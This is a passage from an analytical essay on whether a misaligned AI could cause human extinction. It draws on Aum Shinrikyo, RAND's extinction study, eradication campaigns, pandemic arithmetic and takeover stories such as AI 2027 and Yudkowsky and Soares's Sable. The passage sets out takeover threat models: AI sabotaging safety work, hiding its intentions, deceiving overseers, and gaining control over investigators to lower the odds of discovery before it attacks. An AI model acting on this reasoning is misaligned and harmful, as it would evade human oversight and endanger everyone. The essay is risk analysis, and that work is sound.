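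The same is true of adding routes. Each one needs preparation and perhaps more helpers, any of whom might make a mistake or inform the authorities. Suppose that each route has an independent 10% chance of working, that preparing it carries an independent 20% chance of discovery, and that discovering one route lets defenders stop them all. With n routes, the chance of success is:

0.8^n × (1 − 0.9^n)

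The chance of success is 8% for one route, rises to 14% for four and falls to 7% for ten, so an adversary using more than four would do better to use fewer. But if the chance of discovery is only 5% per route, ten routes give a 39% chance of success, compared with 9.5% for one. More routes therefore mainly help an adversary that is good at hiding or whose opponents would not recognise what they had found.

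### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that pursued several kinds of weapon in the 1990s, is the nearest thing to a test of these arguments on human adversaries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the people working on them included a doctor and a scientist with postgraduate training in virology.

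Aum wanted to start the apocalypse. It worked on biological and chemical weapons in parallel, bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, and acquired military equipment from the former Soviet Union. Its repeated biological attacks in and around Tokyo do not seem to have harmed anyone, and it then relied on nerve gas. An attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, according to PSIA's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's security intelligence agency. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. The 22 deaths from the two attacks fell far short of the group's aim.

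The cult's own failings partly explain why so much money and effort achieved so little. Its members were drawn to fantasies such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and Bleek says they had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical problems. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that sound scientific judgement is hard to exercise in a paranoid and sometimes violent group.

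The biological programme also failed because of problems in the work itself. Its head had studied a related subject but lacked the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Bleek thinks the programme probably failed at the first step, and that several later steps would probably have stopped it anyway. We would expect this from the many-steps argument.

The cult's routes were not independent either, since one unrelated police inquiry set back both its chemical and biological programmes. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but Aum took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled both sets of facilities. Discovery was far from certain, though. In 1993, neighbours complained about a smell from one of the biological attacks and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway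 attack.

The case also gives some support to the one-success argument. Aum turned to chemical weapons partly because its biological ones had failed, so one route made up for another. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. One of the co-authors, the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, according to Fox News' *Study*. They can go on firing blanks, he said, "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." The comparison fits an attack that kills a dozen people better than it fits extinction, because even Aum's successful route never came close to achieving what the cult wanted.

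### Would a more capable planner do better?

Aum is only one case, and a strange one, but later groups have not done better. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Hummel (2026) reports that since September 2001 terrorists have experimented only with crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people. This is mostly because few groups tried and their abilities were limited.

Marshall and Juelich, whose article Vladimir Ovchinsky summarises in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026), dispute the claim that Aum failed despite having the right experts. They argue that its members may have lacked the particular knowledge they needed, and that the cult's structure and secrecy kept what they did know from shaping important decisions. Marshall and Juelich think terrorists with help from AI might avoid these mistakes. Bleek, writing long before current AI systems, also thought that later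 groups might be less inept.

A misaligned AI acting for itself would differ from Aum even more than a well-advised terrorist group would. It would not need to chase fantasies, and it could keep working on a dull problem for as long as it took. It could run copies of itself instead of recruiting followers, so fewer people could inform on it. If it needed people for physical work, it might hire some who did not know what they were working on. Ordinary members of Aum probably helped make the group's weapons without knowing it.

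An AI would still need people or robots to do physical work, and it could learn some things only by trying them. The 2011 study found that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that in Aum's case this led to disruption. Staying secret might also take more effort for an AI than it did for Aum, because many people are watching AI systems for signs of a plot against humanity, and nobody was watching for that when Aum began as a yoga group.

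How far Aum's failure applies to an AI depends on which steps are hard. In an invented example, a route has five steps that are mostly thinking and five that are mostly physical work. A human group with a 60% chance at each step has a 0.6% chance of completing all ten. An AI with a 99% chance at each thinking step, but still 60% at each physical one, has a 7% chance overall. If it can also raise the physical steps to 80%, by planning them better or making fewer mistakes, its chance is 31%. Aum's failure is good evidence that the physical steps are hard for people, but it doesn't show how much easier better planning would make them.

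## Reaching the last survivors

A disaster that kills nearly everyone can still fail to cause extinction if it misses a few isolated groups. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a threat could directly kill everyone. It could act everywhere at once, like a gamma-ray burst. People could carry it wherever they go, like an infection. Or someone could deliberately try to reach everyone. Otherwise, a disaster would reach everyone only through extraordinarily bad luck.

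The hardest people to reach include isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a well-stocked shelter. An infection might never reach them, but an adversary could search for them. Finding scattered survivors is a very different task from killing people in crowded cities, though, and the adversary might have to do it after most factories and power stations had stopped working.

### The RAND study

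In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could overcome these difficulties. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reason given in the hypothesis was that humans are too numerous, too adaptable and too widely scattered.

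The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They also ignored any outcome short of extinction. Vermeer admits that the team was sceptical about the danger from AI. The team also doubted that forecasts of the risk, which often fall between 0% and 10% by 2100, were much use to governments.

Researchers chose three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the human species (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each.

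The team concluded that even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), an article that quotes the report at length, lists the ways the researchers thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

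The team was less sure about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought engineered disease might come closer to killing everyone it infected. The main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger. An AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them some other way.

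The figure of 800,000 survivors applies only if everybody catches the disease. If isolation kept just one person in 1,000 from catching it, about eight million more people would survive, ten times as many as would survive infection.

In the report, the researchers could not determine whether disease is a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer's article is a little more definite and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

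The researchers came closest to disproving their hypothesis with climate change. They agreed that an AI could not kill everyone just by speeding up global warming, since people could move as far as the poles. But they concluded that an AI could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately heating it far more than carbon dioxide emissions could. According to The Sociable, they called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

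Heating of this kind would leave no refuge on the surface habitable for long, so an adversary would not need to search for survivors. Distance and stored food protect people from an infection, but here they would only delay death. The adversary's greatest difficulties would come earlier, when it would have to run industry on an enormous scale while hiding the purpose and effects from everyone who monitors the climate. The researchers identified a way to cause human extinction but did not show that AI would make it much more likely. They found it unclear what AI would add, since the physical danger does not depend on AI.

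They examined each danger mainly on its own but accepted that a capable adversary might combine them. They also noted that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so even a population large enough to recover might die out. An adversary might therefore not have to kill the last survivors itself. But this is a weaker threat than a continued attack, because large natural disasters are rare and survivors could recover between them.

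### What an AI would need

From these cases, the RAND researchers drew up a list of four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to survive and keep operating without people.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, since developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already observed that it can scheme and deceive.

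The researchers included the aim of extinction because they thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk requires no explicit intention to harm humanity and can also arise from competition between developers or failures within organisations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their definition of catastrophe includes the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control. A careless company might cause a collapse, but killing the last people on a remote island would probably take more than carelessness.

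Even so, RAND's requirement may be slightly too strict. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that someone trying to reach everybody for another reason might kill them by mistake. For example, an AI might try to give the whole world a medical treatment that turned out to be fatal.

It may become easier for an AI to gain control of physical systems. In a separate paper, researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Many capable robots would make it easier for an AI to act without human helpers, though the robots would still need power, maintenance and spare parts.

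Persuasion and secrecy would help an AI most at the beginning. Few people would knowingly help to kill everyone, including themselves, so most helpers would have to misunderstand what they were doing. Once most of humanity had died, the survivors would know that something was wrong, even if they did not know the cause, and an AI that depended on human help would have to replace that help.

The greatest obstacle for present AI systems is probably that they need people to keep them running. The RAND researchers expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out both sides of the debate about AI risk, includes the optimistic argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself. On this argument, a superintelligent AI that destroyed civilisation would stop working too,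 and some humans would still be alive.

This argument is strong when applied to an AI that attacks before securing its electricity supply. But a system intelligent enough to plan an extinction would presumably know that it needed electricity, and could wait until robots or loyal people had made its supply secure. The need for electricity therefore makes a sensible AI less likely to attack immediately, but does not rule out a later attack. The delay would also give people more time to notice what the AI was doing.

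The four requirements are not independent. An AI that could persuade people to do almost anything could more easily gain control of factories and get workers to build what it needed. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the AI's chance of success. For the same reason, treating several attack routes as independent can lead to an overestimate.

Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. Vermeer instead recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. Most of these measures would help even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

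### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply in June 2025 objecting that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three dangers people already know about. The group argued that by studying only those three, the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they were.

The group also thought RAND had overlooked the usual way of defeating an enemy. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and the rest of the population submits. The group gave the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about 0.01%.

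On this view, an AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later. It might not need much force, because it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to work for it. Once nobody could remove it from power, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period, if that was its goal.

Readers who commented on the reply asked for a concrete example. One argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so the obvious way to refute RAND was to describe a strategy its researchers had missed. The same reader accused the group of unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The group answered that controlling a population makes it easier to kill, as many genocides have shown.

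It is fair to ask for an example, because nobody can test a plan that hasn't been described, but this requirement limits RAND's method. The hypothesis concerned scenarios that people can describe, so an AI's ability to find a plan nobody had thought of could not count as evidence against it. A failed search by three people over three kinds of danger is some evidence that extinction would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about what a far better planner could find.

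The argument about control is the better part of the reply because it does not depend on an unknown weapon. An AI that governed people could get around two of RAND's obstacles. It could have people build and maintain whatever it needed to survive without them, and it could prevent them from fleeing or preparing shelters.

The Dutch example is weaker support than it seems. The 0.01% leaves out everyone who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. More importantly, the surrender gave Germany control of the territory and of the officials who had stayed behind, but not the ability to find every person in the country. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with the cooperation of many Dutch officials, but thousands of others survived because people hid them.

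That history supports the group's claim that control makes mass killing easier. But the occupying state had years to search a small, crowded country and still did not find everyone it was looking for. The Allies ended the occupation after five years, while the group is worried about an AI whose control might never end. A surrender would also mean little to peoples who have no contact with the outside world.

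### Removing the last animal from an island

Researchers have measured how hard it is to reach the last member of a population, though in animals and a virus rather than people. Unlike the Australians who released diseases among rabbits, conservationists on many smaller islands have tried to remove every introduced rat, cat or goat to save native species.

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) records 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts, excluding cases in which the animals later returned, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. The success rate was 73% for mice and 96% for stoats, mongooses and similar predators.

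Hunters who try to reach the last animal therefore usually succeed, but most of them were working in very small places. Half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about ten hectares or less. The success rate was also lower on inhabited islands (82%) than on uninhabited ones (about 90%). In another 167 cases, the animals came back after the campaign. Spatz and colleagues note that people tend not to report failures, so the true success rate may be lower than 88%.

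Santiago, an island of 585 square kilometres in the Galápagos, has one of the best records of what it costs to remove the last animals. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011) report in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* that hunters removed 79,579 goats there in four and a half years, for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats, just over 1% of the total, took a third of the money and a third of the time. They cost about $2,000 each, compared with an average of about $52 for the others, and the very last cost more than $10,000 each. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2019), the final 5% of goats were as difficult to remove as the first 95%.

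The last animals cost so much to kill because hunters have to search nearly the same area however few remain. Suppose each search of an island costs the same and finds half of the remaining animals. Six searches would reduce 79,579 goats to about 1,200, and another ten would leave about one. More than 60% of the cost would go on fewer than 2% of the goats. The actual share on Santiago was lower, partly because shooting tens of thousands of animals is expensive in itself and partly because the hunters changed their methods.

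By the same arithmetic, it would take 13 searches to reduce 8.2 billion people to about a million and another 20 to find the last person. The model is crude, since no real search would keep finding exactly half. But it shows how a campaign could kill 99.99% of humanity and still have most of its searches left to do.

The new method on Santiago relied on goats' tendency to seek out other goats. The team released some with radio collars and followed them to the rest. It then applied what it had learned to Isabela, an island almost eight times as large, where it hunted mostly from helicopters. The work there cost $9 per hectare, compared with $110 on Santiago. An adversary that could learn from experience might also find each search easier than the last.

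But people limited even this campaign. The planners at first left out southern Isabela, partly because a small town there made the work too complicated. By 2011 goats survived on only three islands in the Galápagos, all of them inhabited. People had put goats back on islands at least nine times since 2000. Some wanted a source of food, while others used the threat of new goats to demand fishing permits. Three years after the authorities declared Santiago free of goats, someone released six there, and monitoring the island and removing them cost over $32,000.

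Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009) conclude in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* that island size probably no longer limits the removal of goats and similar animals. They expect the remaining difficulties to be inhabited islands, the cost of finding the last few animals and the problem of confirming that none are left.

### The search for the last case of smallpox

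Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* gives an estimate of 50 million cases a year in the 1950s. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967. D. A. Henderson, who directed it, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) that the number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 to five by 1973. Health workers found the last natural case four years later, on 26 October 1977, in Somalia, which had not been one of the five.

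In India, reports of new smallpox cases usually arrived too late to be useful or never arrived. About 130,000 health workers therefore searched every village, and eventually every house, in repeated sweeps lasting ten days. At first they found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, the searches revealed thousands of unrecorded outbreaks. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

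Each case found near the end of the eradication campaign took a great deal of work. *Smallpox* describes how staff kept patients at or near home, brought them food and hired guards to watch them day and night. Staff also listed and vaccinated the residents of every village within five kilometres.

Smallpox lasted longest where governments had the least control. Ethiopia was in the middle of a civil war, and officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they became epidemics. The two countries were also fighting each other over land. More than 3,000 of the region's nomads caught the disease before health workers contained it.

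The smallpox campaign continued after the last case was found, because nobody could yet be sure that it was the last. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes how health workers offered rewards for reports of new cases and collected tens of thousands of samples from people with a fever and rash. The WHO did not declare smallpox eradicated until 1980. An adversary trying to kill everyone would also be unsure whether it had found the last survivor, but it could keep searching without needing to declare success.

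Henderson thought that any of several obstacles could have stopped the smallpox campaign and that it succeeded partly through luck. By 2013, it was the only success among seven global programmes to eradicate a disease. The polio programme, which was meant to take 12 years, was in its 25th.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* explains that the virus had no animal host, did not persist in people without causing symptoms, and caused an illness anyone could recognise. A single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Malaria and polio each lack some of these features, and attempts to eradicate them have taken far longer or failed.

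### How people differ from goats and viruses

People can understand that something is hunting them. Goats may learn to run from a helicopter, but they cannot work out why it has come or warn goats on another island. Human survivors could move, hide supplies, mislead whoever was searching for them and fight back. People could also prepare before a catastrophe began. Eradicating smallpox took a decade even though the virus could not do any of these things.

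The smallpox campaign also had help that an adversary would lack, because most people wanted the disease gone. Health workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked whether they knew anyone who had it, since children of about 8 to 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages. Survivors of a catastrophe would have every reason to protect one another, though an adversary might still deceive or threaten some of them.

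Scale is another difficulty, since the land outside Antarctica covers almost 30,000 times the area of Isabela. People live in deserts, forests, mountains and cities, so a method that worked in one place might be useless in another.

Some differences would help an adversary. Humans reproduce much more slowly than goats or rats, so a small group could not quickly replace the people it lost. The conservation campaigns also had modest budgets, needed local support and tried to avoid harming other wildlife. An AI with the resources of a country might have none of these restrictions. Estimates based on past campaigns could therefore understate what a powerful adversary could do, just as they could understate how well people would resist one.

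It is also unclear how much building special refuges would help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a proposal for isolated underground shelters where people would always be living. They also cite the researcher Nick Beckstead's argument that such shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. A refuge can protect people from a pandemic even if everyone knows where it is, but a well-known refuge might be one of the first places an adversary attacks.

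The greatest uncertainty is how many chances an adversary would get. Suppose survivors hold out in 100 separate places and an adversary has an 88% chance of wiping out the people in each, matching the success rate on islands. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding everywhere is 0.88^100, or about 1 in 360,000. If it can make three independent attempts at each place, its chance rises to 99.83% per place and about 84% overall.

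Real attempts would not be independent, since survivors would learn from each one and a well-hidden group might escape all three for the same reason. But the calculation shows why RAND's requirement that an AI survive without people matters so much. An AI that stopped working when civilisation collapsed would get only one attempt and would almost certainly miss someone, while one that could keep itself running for decades could repeat the attempt as often as it needed to.

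The AI would also need a reason to come back for the last survivors, who would be the hardest people to find and, at least for a long time, the least able to interfere with anything it wanted. The conservationists on Santiago spent $2 million killing the last 1,000 goats because those goats could have repopulated the island. An AI might kill the last people for the same reason if it looked far enough ahead, but one that had killed only to protect itself might decide that a few scattered villages were not worth the effort.

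## How long extinction would take

A search for the last survivors could go on for decades, but most deaths might come much earlier. The table below gives the approximate time from the first harm to the peak in deaths. The asteroid in the table is large enough to ruin harvests worldwide.

| Threat | Where the clock starts | Time to peak deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe | Outbreak at Kaffa, 1346 | 2 to 3 years |
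| 1918 influenza | First recognised cases, March 1918 | 7 to 8 months |
| COVID-19 | First known cases, December 2019 | 13 to 17 months |
| Asteroid winter | Impact | Perhaps 1 to 2 years |
| Climate change | Already under way | Decades at least |

The COVID-19 figure is a range because reported deaths peaked in January 2021, while estimates that include unreported deaths peak around May. The asteroid figure is a rough guess that depends on how long stored food would last.

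None of these pandemics killed everyone, so an extinction would take longer than the times given here. Influenza deaths peaked in the autumn of 1918, for example, but quarantine largely kept the disease out of Australia until 1919.

### A disease that doubles every three days

Suppose a disease starts with one person and the number of people infected doubles every three days. After 96 days, or 32 doublings, 4.3 billion people have caught it. Another doubling would bring the total to 8.6 billion on day 99, more than the world's population.

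By day 69, only about one person in 1,000 has caught the disease. Everyone else catches it in the last 30 days.

Real epidemics slow down before that as they run out of people to infect. A simple way to allow for this is the logistic equation, in which N is the world's population and t is the number of days:

number infected = N / (1 + (N − 1) × 2^(−t/3))

With 8.2 billion people, half the world is infected by day 99 instead of all of it. By day 119, 99% have been infected, and by about day 159 only 8,200 people remain uninfected. The last person catches the disease around day 198, so the second half of humanity takes about as long to infect as the first.

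Even this estimate is too fast, because the equation assumes that infected people stay infectious forever and that anyone can meet anyone else. In March 2020, COVID-19 cases were doubling about every three days in several countries, but people then kept apart, and deaths took more than a year to peak.

### How much time a response needs

Scientists in China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by a large trial almost eleven months later, on 2 December, and it took about another year for half the world's people to receive a full course. On the 99-day timeline, that first authorisation would have come more than seven months too late.

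People can act sooner than that by avoiding one another. To make 33 doublings last eleven months, they would have to slow the spread until infections doubled only every ten days. If nobody noticed the disease until day 60, about a million people would already have it and only 13 doublings would remain, so each would have to take about 25 days to leave eleven months for a vaccine. People could also end the epidemic without a vaccine if they cut contacts enough for new infections to fall.

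A natural epidemic gives some warning because it harms people as it spreads. An adaptive adversary, such as a misaligned AI, could do most of its preparation before harming anyone, then attack when people were least able to respond. This might take longer than a pandemic, but people would notice only the last stage.

Waiting also gives others more time to discover the plan. If a hypothetical adversary needs 30 months to prepare and has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, its chance of being discovered over the whole period is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If it first gained control over the people who would investigate, and so cut the monthly chance to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 3%. A patient adversary therefore has a good reason to seek control long before it attacks.

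### The "race" ending of AI 2027

Events happen in that order in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional history of the next few years written as a forecast. Everybody dies in one of its two endings, called "race".

In September 2027, researchers at a fictional American company find signs that its most capable AI is sabotaging their safety work. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The AI then designs a successor to serve its own goals. By December, the successor is much better than any person at every kind of mental work, and powerful officials increasingly depend on it. This is probably the last month when people could still have kept control.

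No attack comes for another two and a half years. AI helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and directs factories that build huge numbers of robots. The leading American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor. In mid-2030, that successor decides that people are an obstacle to its expanding industry and kills them, most within hours, with biological weapons and then drones.

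The scenario takes hours if measured from the first deaths, but about two and a half years if measured from the loss of control, which is longer than influenza in 1918 or COVID-19 took to reach its peak. The figure of hours depends on an imaginary weapon, so it isn't evidence that anything could kill so many people so quickly.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the long wait in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said the AIs are "not in a rush", because people can no longer take back control and the AIs want to be certain they can survive alone. Some people argue that an AI would hurry because every year of delay puts a few more galaxies out of its reach. Lifland thinks this loss would be too small a share of everything it could gain to matter much.

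The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the delay of years must come from the time needed to build things, since the AI's intelligence had been growing far too quickly to explain it. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic, but said the authors had not thought much about the exact timing. The figure of two and a half years is therefore best read as an illustration.

The scenario's time estimates could easily be too short. They assume that the robot economy would double in about a year without human help, compared with about 20 years for today's economy. One argument given for this rate is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't produce the mines, power stations and chip plants it relies on, and an AI that wanted to survive without people would need all of these. If its industry had to grow to eight times its starting size,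 the three doublings would take three years at one year each, but 15 years at five years each.

The scenario also assumes that AI greatly speeds up its own development, that one company stays ahead of its American competitors, and that a misaligned AI can pass its goals on to its successor. Lifland now thinks a close race between companies is more likely. Several competing AIs might make a takeover harder, because companies could use some of them to watch for others that had escaped. But if all the AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate.

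### How the authors have changed their forecasts

The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates several times. At publication, they thought AI was most likely to match the best human experts in 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 and then moved it to about 2030, according to AXRP.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the group judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It also lowered its model's probability of very rapid progress after programming is fully automated, because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from better methods.

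A much larger change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI ones. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development very much.

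Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

If these forecasts are right, a takeover in the next few years is more likely, and so is extinction, but the killing wouldn't be any quicker once it started. An AI could take over next year and still spend decades preparing to survive without people.

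### Yudkowsky and Soares's story

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described a much faster extinction than the one in *AI 2027*. He wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second.

The story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is much slower. An AI called Sable escapes unnoticed from the company that made it, then acquires money and human helpers. It releases an engineered disease that kills many people but leaves most alive. The survivors need AI to treat them and robots to do the work of the dead, so they give AI more and more of what it wants. Humanity dies out only later, when Sable has invented technology far beyond anything people have and its industry makes the planet too hot to live on.

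Sable, the AI in the story, cannot kill everyone at the start because it still needs people to keep its computers running. The story works only if Sable can hide its intentions, no other AI or government stops it, and it can invent and build extraordinary machines without years of failed experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration of how people could lose, and they are much more confident about the ending than about the events leading to it. They don't say when it will happen, so its timing can't be compared with real events. The story helps explain why an AI might delay, but it is poor evidence about how long the delay would be.

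### RAND's finding on warning time

RAND researchers were more optimistic, concluding in a 2025 report that a threat capable of causing extinction would probably unfold slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

The finding applies best to an AI that deliberately heats the planet, because it would have to wait for the climate to change. It applies less well to disease. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI could probably spread engineered pathogens rapidly around the world, which might leave people very little time before the first wave of deaths. People would have most of their time to respond after that wave, when isolated communities were still alive but much of the world's medicine and industry was gone.

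Extra time also helps only if people understand what is happening and can still act. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the robots and factories for about two years, but most people are pleased with them because each week without an attack makes AI seem more trustworthy. People have plenty of time to respond, but by then the AI's advice guides governments and its robots could defeat any resistance.

In the discussion below *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI in secure control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. RAND's finding is therefore reassuring about an AI that attacks while people remain in charge, but much less so about one that takes control first.

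Secure control is a large assumption, however. The longer an AI waited, the more chances there would be for its systems to fail, its goals to change, its copies to disagree or a rival AI to appear. People might not regain control even then, but the outcome of a wait of centuries is harder to predict than that of a wait of two years.

### Losing control without an attack

People might also lose control without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and culture have served people partly because they depended on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI filled most of these roles, those in charge would have less reason to care what ordinary people wanted. For example, a government that got most of its income from taxing AI companies could ignore a strike much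 more easily.

Each change would make the others more likely. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would grow richer and could lobby for laws that helped them replace more. Governments that tried to slow the process would worry about falling behind other countries. Every decision might look reasonable to the person making it, even as humanity lost the ability to change course.

All this could happen over years or decades, even if no AI deceived anyone and each system did more or less what its owner asked.

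A slow process would give people time to object. Voters could tax AI, limit its use or share out its profits, and they could use AI themselves to understand where events were heading. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people object through the same institutions they would be losing control of. Their worry is serious, but it depends on competition staying strong enough that any country or company that holds back loses out.

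Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI does not in itself amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still be able to overrule a system, replace it or reform the institutions that use it. They suggest thinking about the danger as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can control

When AI improves faster than people's means of controlling it, the gap between the two widens. A widening gap may still be safe if controls were strong to begin with, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. There is no agreed way to measure either AI's abilities or people's means of controlling it, so even those living through a loss of control would find it very hard to say when it had happened.

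Extinction might follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and food until many could no longer afford to live. That could take generations, or never happen, since people without influence could remain comfortable as long as the economy produced far more than they needed.

### Fast takeovers and slow extinctions

The published accounts of AI agree much less about how quickly people would die than about the importance of losing control:

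| Account | How people lose control | Time from then to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Within about three months of the warning signs | About two and a half years |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | In secret, with no date given | Long enough for machines to replace people |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Over years or decades | Unknown, and perhaps never |

Only *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky's 2022 remark support the claim that AI would kill people faster than a pandemic, and only if time is measured from the first deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports a different claim, that AI is very likely to cause extinction if anyone builds a superintelligent system. RAND's work gives little support to either claim. Kulveit and colleagues mainly give reasons to expect a loss of control.

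For estimating the yearly chance of extinction, when people lose control matters more than when the last person dies. If an AI took over in 2028 and killed the last person in 2100, the best chance to prevent extinction would have been before 2028. An asteroid could start killing people within minutes of impact, but astronomers might have had decades to deflect it.

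## What AI systems can do now and how defenders adapt

To take control of the world and later do without people, a misaligned AI would need to plan over long periods, solve hard technical problems, influence people, act in the physical world and keep itself running without human upkeep. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence on these abilities in February, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. Some experts thought human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

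Events later in 2026 overtook parts of that assessment, especially on planning and technical skill. There is much less new evidence about physical work.

### Long planning and technical skill

In February, the best AI agents (systems that use tools and work through many steps with little supervision) succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person just over two hours. They succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 25 minutes. They lost track of longer jobs, and a pop-up advertisement could disrupt their work. But the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in a little under four years.

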